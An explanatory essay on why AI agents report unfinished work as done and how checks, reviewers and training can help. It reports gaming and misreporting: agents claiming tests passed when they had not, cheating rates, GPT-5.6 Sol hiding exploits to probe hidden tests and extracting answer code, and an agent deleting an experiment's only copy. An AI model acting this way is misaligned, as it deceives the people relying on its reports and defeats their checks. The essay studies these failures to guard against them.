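The checks in the middle column take little computation, and a harness can run them automatically. They would have caught the mismatched narration, and probably many of the shots with too much dialogue. They are less useful for action, because a speaking rate can't be used to estimate how long "he climbs the stairs, hears a noise and bars the door" will take, and a video generator may need more or less time for it than a human actor would.

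A check on a film's length also needs a target length. The maker had asked for a "feature-length" film, and the Academy Awards rules count anything over 40 minutes as a feature, so a program using that definition would have accepted Fable's 49-minute plan. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it too. Rejecting the plan required knowing that audiences expect a feature to last about twice as long, and that this novel has enough story to fill the time.

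## Knowing when the work is finished and good enough

Fable correctly calculated that its storyboard ran 49 minutes but misjudged what the maker meant by a feature film. An agent decides whether to stop by comparing what it thinks it has produced with what it thinks it was asked to produce, and it can stop too soon if it is wrong about either.

Sometimes the agent understands the request but is wrong about the result. *Babysitting the Agent* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a coding agent that redesigned the festival pages of a social app for live music. All 543 automated tests passed, and the agent looked at a screenshot and reported the job as done. On the live site, the banner was a solid black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks, which a person would have discovered by tapping one.

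Over two weeks in spring 2026, Meiklejohn logged 56 notable failures by agents that mostly ran Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The most common was premature completion, which means reporting a task as finished when part of it is missing or broken. In 27 of the 56 failures, the agent claimed that something worked and Meiklejohn found that it didn't. Since the log doesn't count all the tasks the agents did, it can't be used to estimate how often they wrongly reported a task as finished.

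### Four causes of a false "done"

An agent that wrongly reports a task as finished may have forgotten a requirement, checked too little, misjudged the quality, or known that the work was unfinished. The final message can look the same in all four cases, but reading the rest of the run or running a short follow-up test can often show which one occurred.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
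|---|---|
| Forgotten requirement | The agent finds and fixes the fault when someone repeats the requirement without mentioning the fault |
| Too little checking | The agent never inspected the faulty part, and recognises the fault as soon as it does |
| Poor judgement of quality | The agent inspected the faulty part and approved it, or prefers it to better work in a direct comparison |
| Knowing misreport | The agent's reasoning or notes describe the work as unfinished, while its report to the user describes it as done |

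Suppose the filmmaker finds that shot 212 still contains a wristwatch that the notes asked to have removed. The filmmaker could show the clip and that one note to the model in a fresh session and ask whether the clip complies. If the model answers yes, it can't see the watch or doesn't count it as a fault. If it answers no, it can catch the fault, and the record of the original run should show whether the agent ever opened the clip. If the agent opened it and wrote that the watch was still there, but then reported every note as fixed, the report was knowingly false.

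An agent can overlook what is in its context, so a report that contradicts the context isn't necessarily a knowing misreport. One of Meiklejohn's agents claimed that the local tests had passed when the only recent test run came from a different branch, a separate version of the code. The agent may have confused the two branches, or it may have used the old result as an excuse. Its reasoning at that moment could help show which. So could an experiment that varied whether the agent expected anyone to check, since honest mix-ups shouldn't become more common when it expects no check.

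### How often agents cheat

Tests of cheating come closest to measuring deliberate misreporting. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The table gives the rates for recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with the two highest rates:

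| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating overlaps only partly with false reports of completion. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

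An agent that says an untested web page works, and believes it, would not be cheating under METR's definition. Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that 99.2% of its completion reports are correct. METR also thinks the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rates may not carry over to other settings.

Low rates of cheating can still matter on a large project. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating in each session, it would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 sessions. Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, which would lower that figure. But an agent that never cheats can still submit poor work that it believes is good.

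### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tested whether agents can do the jobs of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October results for six leading models. The tasks covered five kinds of work that Epoch does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools as an employee would.

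Epoch graded the results against a rubric, a list of the qualities it expects in an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the highest average, 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

An agent that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the work, because the remaining items may be the hardest. The agents could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had more trouble turning them into runnable experiments. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. After seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a graph so crowded with information that it failed to communicate. An Epoch designer given the same job made a clean, simple chart.

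GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities without first checking whether its own set-up could have caused them. Forgetting doesn't explain the error, because Astra had seen the missing answers.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

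On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model might favour its own work because it recognises it, or because it judges with the same taste it writes with. Either way, asking for another draft may not help much, since the agent could reject a better version. This may be one reason agents in the *AgentTime* experiments seldom scored higher when they worked longer.

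Epoch's staff know the house style and each project's purpose better than any agent could from a set of files, which gives them an advantage that has little to do with general ability. Epoch also removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once agents can do them, the average will understate progress.

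Freelance projects give a rough idea of how often agents fail because their work is poor and how often because it is incomplete. A reader's comment on the October report cites the Remote Labor Index, in which agents attempted 240 real freelance projects. Among the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects, but these results come from much older models.

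### AI-designed evaluations and philosophical arguments

METR's November update included tasks with no answer key, so people had to judge the results. In one, Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running. An agent that checked its design only against that minimum would stop before it had made anything METR wanted.

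In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which was also one of the five tasks that METR (2026) used in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is correct, but people can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

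The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, and how good it is overall. A short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

One position is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a poor objection, because that premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, which makes all of her moral beliefs true. Three experts gave the critique overall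 scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 rated its correctness at 1.0 and its strength at 0.9. The critique sounds like a familiar objection from philosophy, and the model accepted it with little scrutiny.

One way to score a model is to check whether it ranks critiques of the same position in the right order. If the human ratings are *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, and a position has *N* pairs of critiques, the error for that position is

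(1/*N*) Σ |*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*|

where the sum includes only the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Ranking a worthless critique above a perfect one adds 1 to the sum, while swapping two critiques rated 0.30 and 0.35 adds only 0.05.

Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models generally did better, but reasoning before answering didn't typically help. A model might score well by recognising the style of a critique, since long ones by the researchers are almost always strong and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. On the other hand, a model that disagrees with Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques, isn't necessarily wrong.

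An agent needs the same skill when a reviewer criticises its work, to decide which objections to act on. If it can't tell a valid objection from one that merely sounds familiar, it may change something that was right and leave the real fault in place.

### Evidence that judgement is improving

Some of the strongest evidence of better judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always runs them, so differences in the results should reflect the choice of experiments more than programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts.

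The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, for a total gain of eight- to tenfold by October. This implies that the best models in December were only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts. So a claim that models lack research judgement can go out of date within a year.

This result is compatible with Epoch's. In *TasteVal*, each experiment returns a result that can correct a bad guess, and the researchers can compare how much computing power different people and models used. A graphic designer who removes a label from a chart gets no such result to check the decision against. An agent can also choose experiments efficiently for a given problem without deciding which problem is worth studying or which finding a reader most needs to know.

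Creative work has also improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his newsletter, with no further feedback. It produced a video with a twist ending, and Mollick saw creativity and judgement in the result. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

This is one person's view of one video, and the loose request let Fable choose a subject and style that suited its abilities. Such a request tests an agent's taste, but hardly tests whether it can satisfy 400 notes on someone else's film.

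### A proof that a computer can check

An agent can achieve a great deal when it can check its work exactly, as it can in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

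Without a checker, even a tiny error rate would make a proof of that length unreliable. If each line independently had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the proof would contain 17 errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 24 million. Lean rejects invalid steps, so the agent can try again until each step passes, and later parts of the proof can safely build on it.

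Exact checking also protects against most causes of premature completion. An agent can forget how it proved an earlier result and still use it, because the result remains proved. It also can't overlook an unproved step. Lean lets an author mark a gap and continue, but it tracks every result that depends on the gap. A confident message from the agent doesn't affect whether the proof passes.

Lean can't show whether a line of attack will succeed, since a thousand correct steps may lead nowhere. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That is much easier than reading the proof, because the statement and its definitions are far shorter.

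Lean also doesn't measure any other quality of a proof. A version posted on November 25 had 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions. Lean accepts either one, though a reader would have good reason to prefer the shorter.

Nobody has a comparable check for a film's coherence. Each shot of two characters hailing a waterfall may look fine alone, and the viewer sees the fault only after working out where everything is. The 849 clips in *The House on the Borderland* form about 360,000 pairs, and some inconsistencies involve more than two clips. A program would also need a rule for what counts as a fault. In Hodgson's story, a sudden change of place might be a continuity error or part of the recluse's visions, and the film-maker has to decide which.

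Most work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a film. Software has tests, for example, but they cover only part of what users care about. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress has sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify an answer. Epoch warns that other kinds of work may not have had the same speed-up.

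### Acceptance tests

An acceptance test defines in advance what the finished work must do. It helps most when somebody writes it from the original request, because a test the agent writes afterwards may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. For the festival pages, a useful test would have opened the site, clicked a card and confirmed that the right festival appeared.

Meiklejohn added 52 guardrails in two weeks, each in response to a particular failure. One blocked the agent from submitting code unless the tests had run since the last change. Each guardrail worked against the problem it was written for, but false claims of success made up 11 of 22 logged failures in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second. The rise in failures suggests that the guardrails left many other ways to fail. It doesn't show that they made things worse, because the agent may have done more work in the second week.

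A check also has to be hard to pass without doing the work. Meiklejohn's template asked for a screenshot of each change working, and the agent ignored the instruction even after Meiklejohn made it more forceful. A screenshot of the festival pages wouldn't have exposed the dead cards either. Meiklejohn now plans to require evidence that somebody has used a feature, not just that it appears on the screen. As Sol's exploits showed, an agent that might cheat also shouldn't have access to the tests or their answers.

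### Independent reviewers

A reviewer in a fresh session can compare the original request with the result without reading the worker's long history or its claims of success. This should catch many forgotten requirements and unchecked parts. It helps less with poor judgement if the reviewer shares the worker's weaknesses.

Suppose a piece of work has 100 faults and one review catches 80 of them. If each further reviewer independently catches 80% of what remains, two reviews leave 4 faults on average and three leave fewer than 1. But if 15 of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, the first review can still catch 80, while about 15 remain after the second review and after the third. A high catch rate on the first review therefore doesn't show that more reviews will find the rest.

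A reviewer model from another company may have different blind spots, but it can also share the important one. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the 49-minute plan that Fable had written. Models also prefer their own output, which is another reason not to let the worker choose between its own draft and a competing one. Large models are weak at locating the first mistake in a run, although Scout, a small trained verifier, does better.

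Disagreement between reviewers can show people which cases to check. Cooper and colleagues had their best AI judges rate a large number of critiques, and added the critiques the judges disagreed on to the dataset. Cooper also rechecked her own ratings where they differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. An agent's harness could similarly send disputed work to a person. But people would also have to inspect some of the work that every reviewer approved, because reviewers can all miss the same error.

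### Staged checks and the cost of review

Human review takes time, which can cancel the benefit of using an agent. If a person needs *h* hours to do a job and *r* hours to review the agent's version, and does the job from scratch whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time only if its chance of success is greater than *r*/*h*. For a four-hour job with a one-hour review, the chance of success must be above 25%. If the agent needs five one-hour rounds of review, the person would have finished sooner alone. Meiklejohn's redesign took five more sets of changes, and Meiklejohn had to say at every step what still didn't work.

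Checking at each stage can catch a fault before other work depends on it. After a pilot crew passed off a tiny placeholder file as a film, Google's film crews had another agent check each of their seven stages. Checking for missing answers after the first few runs of Astra's failed experiment at Epoch could have exposed the low token budget before Astra drew any conclusions. The maker of *The House on the Borderland* could reject the short storyboard before paying for any clips based on it.

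Some faults appear only when the parts are put together. A reviewer can approve a storyboard and every clip made from it, but the finished film can still jump between shots in a way that makes no sense, so somebody has to watch the whole film.

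## Why training produces skilled steps before reliable long runs

A person needs nearly two hours to judge *The House on the Borderland*, while software can check a bug fix in seconds. This difference affects what agents learn because developers have trained them mostly on tasks that software can score.

### Attempt, score, adjust

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an agent, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a harness, a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour that led to good scores becomes more likely. He, Wang and Li (2026), who work on software for training agents, credit this kind of training with impressive gains in mathematics, code and formal reasoning.

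In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each score *Rᵢ* with the group's average *R̄*. In its simplest form, the advantage of an attempt is

*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − *R̄*

Suppose two of eight attempts at a bug fix pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The algorithm raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in the failed ones.

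### What a long attempt costs

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the share of groups with both successes and failures is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸. The table uses invented but plausible figures to compare two tasks, each with a budget of a billion tokens.

| | Ten-minute task | Day-long task |
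|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 10,000 | 2 million |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 500 |
| Groups of eight | 12,500 | 62 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 50% | 1% |
| Groups with both successes and failures | about 12,400 | about 5 |

Developers can narrow this gap by starting the agent from a half-finished project or by scoring parts of the work, but the model still learns far more from tasks it already solves some of the time. *FrogNano* (Sordoni, 2026) reports on a small coding agent whose training tasks were generated to match its current ability, and presents evidence that this matching mattered. As an agent improves, it starts to solve longer tasks and can learn more from them, so skill at short tasks tends to come first.

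Long attempts also slow training down. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *CompactionRL* that a group's finished attempts have to wait for the slowest one. If training continues in the meantime, the finished attempts come from an outdated version of the model.

### Which step earned the reward

A single score at the end of a run doesn't show which steps deserve the credit. In Rahman and colleagues' data, the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment still finished its task. If that run had been used for training and scored only on task completion, the training algorithm would have made the deletion more likely.

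With enough attempts, good steps should turn up more often in successful runs than in failed ones. The number of attempts needed depends on how much one step matters. If a step raises the chance of success from *p₁* to *p₂*, the expected difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance, after *n* attempts with the step and *n* without it:

*n* = 4[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

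In a ten-minute task, reading the error message first might raise the success rate from 50% to 90%. Detecting that difference takes about nine attempts with this step and nine without, or 180,000 tokens in total. In a day-long task, a good decision may matter less. If writing a certain note in the second hour raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, detecting the difference takes about 800 attempts with the note and 800 without. These would use 3.2 billion tokens, more than three times the budget in the table.

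Training can combine evidence from similar decisions in many tasks, so it should need fewer runs than testing each decision separately. A critic, which is a model that learns to estimate the expected final score, *V*, from any point in a run, can reduce the number further. Without discounting, the credit for a step that brings no immediate reward is roughly *V*(after) − *V*(before). If the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.3 after a step, that step gets −0.4, even if the agent later rescues the run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Li and colleagues' critic-based method scored 66.4% and a group-based method scored 61.8%. A critic is harder to train for a task like making a film, where even people may disagree about how well a half-finished one is going.

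### Skills that short tasks rarely exercise

A short task gives an agent little practice in repairing a mistake it made hours earlier. Training does reward recovery when a run succeeds despite a mistake, and this may have weakened self-conditioning in reasoning models. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests a more direct approach, training an agent on mistakes it has repaired. Lessons from three of GAIA's research tasks raised the agent's success rate on a stream of 165 tasks from 36.4% to 52.7%. This shows that an agent can carry lessons to later tasks, which is not quite the same as recovering in the middle of a run.

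An agent also has no reason to keep notes if the whole task fits in its context window. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) discusses Continual-ARC, a test in which small grid puzzles disappear and later return with new inputs. Good notes let an agent solve a returning puzzle with less of its budget. Three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna saved almost none of their budget with the notes they chose to keep. One retrieved its notes on nearly every return, but they contained only general advice. When told to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the same harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could save. So they could write useful notes, but didn't choose the right ones to write without instruction.

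Developers can train this choice by making later rewards depend on it. In one task from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a customer buys a black phone case. Three purchases later, the customer wants a curtain and asks the agent to infer the colour from earlier choices. The agent has a limited context window but can write to files, so recording the colour can earn it a reward several sessions later. In the sequel, *Coding Agent Memory Post-training II* (2026), the harness replaces the agent's context at some point in every task.

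Using a long budget well is another skill that short tasks hardly test. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which gives agents long data-analysis sessions, agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per user request in the late stages than in the early ones. They may have saved some steps by reusing earlier code, but they also did less checking, which makes an early error harder to find. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 differ widely in duration-following, which suggests that training could improve pacing too.

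### Training without a reset

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning restores the environment to a clean state before each attempt. This keeps attempts comparable, but it also removes the consequences of untidy work. If an agent disables a security check to fix a bug and never turns it back on, the reset restores the check and the agent isn't penalized, whereas in real use the next task would start with the check disabled.

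*No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences* (2026), by Romain Froger and co-authors, tests agents on sequences of tasks with no reset between them. According to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, the researchers built these sequences from two benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for software engineering. The conversation, memory, files and effects of earlier actions carried over from one task to the next. Agents that scored well on separate tasks did noticeably worse on the sequences.

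Froger and colleagues' remedy is sequential reinforcement learning, which trains the agent on whole sequences, where its earlier actions limit its later ones. The trained agents became more reliable in continuous sessions, and the improvement carried over to kinds of task they had not been trained on. Voss reports the direction of these results but not their size, so it's unclear how much of the loss this training recovers.

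Robots show a similar pattern. *CRONOS* (2026) tested robot-control models on four tasks in a row. Models trained without resets between tasks did about as well on the first task as models trained in separate episodes, but they did better on later tasks, so a test of single tasks would have missed almost all of the benefit. On the second task, one model succeeded 40% of the time after training without resets and 26% after training in separate episodes. For another model, the figures were 33% and 18%. By the fourth task, training without resets had nearly doubled the first model's success rate and tripled the second's.

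*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests language-model agents on 32 everyday projects that span many web applications. The best configuration completed 38.5% of the subtasks, and no configuration completed a whole project. Agents did substantially worse on subtasks within a project than on the same subtasks alone. Later subtasks use files and decisions from earlier ones, so part of the drop may come from bad inputs rather than a loss of skill. An agent that trains only on separate subtasks doesn't learn to guard against either problem.

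Carrying work forward can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on series of research tasks, with and without a reset between tasks. Keeping earlier work led all five to good solutions sooner on average, though the effect on final results varied widely. In *LongDS-Bench*, a reset partway through a session helped agents that were doing badly and hurt those that were doing well. Chance probably exaggerates that contrast, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they then compared with the reset runs, and an unusually bad score tends to improve on a second try even without a reset.

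Training therefore has to teach agents to leave good files and notes behind, and to distrust bad ones. Chen (2026) describes one way to do this, using long training sequences in which the agent alternates between solving tasks and updating what it has written about its environment.

### Training across context windows

In November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. The model scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 52.8% for the previous model. But it also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain can't be credited to compaction training.

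Cursor measured the effect of summaries more directly by including compaction in the training of its Composer model. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward applies to everything the model wrote during a run, including the summaries. Training therefore favours summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost important information.

Composer's trained summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully designed prompt. They also halved the error caused by compaction on Cursor's own benchmark. An early version of Composer took 170 turns to solve a problem that required getting the game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor. One summary reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 and recorded what worked, what was still broken and what to try next.

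Li and colleagues separated the effects of ordinary training from those of training with compaction. They trained two open-weight models and tested them on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All scores below come from runs with compaction on.

| Extra training | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Reinforcement learning within one context window | 48.2% | 62.5% |
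| Reinforcement learning across windows, without training the summaries | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning across windows, including the summaries | 56.0% | 66.4% |

Ordinary training raised the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, the smaller model, from 47.3% to 52.5% within a single window. With compaction on, the same training left it slightly worse than no training. It had become better at the work but not at continuing from a summary. The larger model did benefit from ordinary training, so the loss isn't inevitable, but both models did best when training included compaction.

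Much of the smaller model's difficulty seems to come from writing the summaries. When Li and colleagues kept it as the agent but had a stronger model write the summaries, its score rose from 50.5% to 55.5%, almost as high as with the full training.

Credit is hard to assign here too, because a summary's effect depends on everything the agent does afterwards. *RECAP* adds a more direct signal. After a compaction, it compares the model's next-word probabilities given the summary with those given the full history. The less a summary changes these probabilities, the better its score. The training also pushes the model to act as it would have with the full history.

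Compared with training on the final score alone, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on web research and from 46.8% to 51.1% on software repairs. Scoring only the summaries did not help consistently, and accuracy on web research fell to 56.7%. The model also had to learn how to use the summaries.

These experiments are still far from a run that lasts days. The smaller model in *CompactionRL* averaged about one compaction per task, whereas some agents in Salle and colleagues' tests averaged 15 to 28. Training on a final score also does little to teach a model to preserve an instruction that the score doesn't cover. This may help explain why GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model in the Codex line, dropped all three anti-cheating rules from most of its summaries.

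### Will longer training tasks close the gap?

One view is that the gap will close as training tasks get longer. An agent that reliably finishes hour-long tasks will sometimes finish day-long ones, which then become useful for training. METR's rising time horizons are consistent with this. So is *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), which found that training on coding tasks raised scores on SWE-Marathon by more than 14 percentage points, even though the training included nothing like SWE-Marathon's multi-hour builds. However, the gain was only four more solved tasks and was not statistically significant on its own.

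If this view is right, making a subtask part of a project should hurt agents' performance less over time, in film-making as well as in programming. Agents should also get better at keeping notes and recovering from mistakes in fields where nobody trained them to do so.

The other view is that agents will lag at work that can't be scored quickly and reliably, however long the training tasks become. One person working full-time would need about 90 years to watch 100,000 films as long as *The House on the Borderland*. A model could score them instead, but the agent might then learn to exploit the model's scoring errors. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks fit this view.

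Developers have started to train agents on such work anyway. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) notes that research on training agents with synthetic tasks has focused on checkable ones. The company instead trained a model on open-ended office work, such as legal chronologies, with rewards designed for each task. The model's scores rose by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. The gain is modest and self-reported, but it suggests that a lack of automatic tests slows training rather than preventing it.

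If scoring is the main obstacle, the length of tasks agents can complete should keep growing where results can be checked, while films, designs and research judgement improve more slowly. Progress should speed up wherever someone finds a reliable way to score the work.

The evidence for the first view is stronger on memory and persistence, which improved in several experiments once training rewarded them. It is weaker on taste, because an agent can succeed at a ten-hour build without knowing whether a scene is dull. If both views are partly right, the next agent to make a feature film will probably work through all 400 of its maker's notes but may still need someone to write them.
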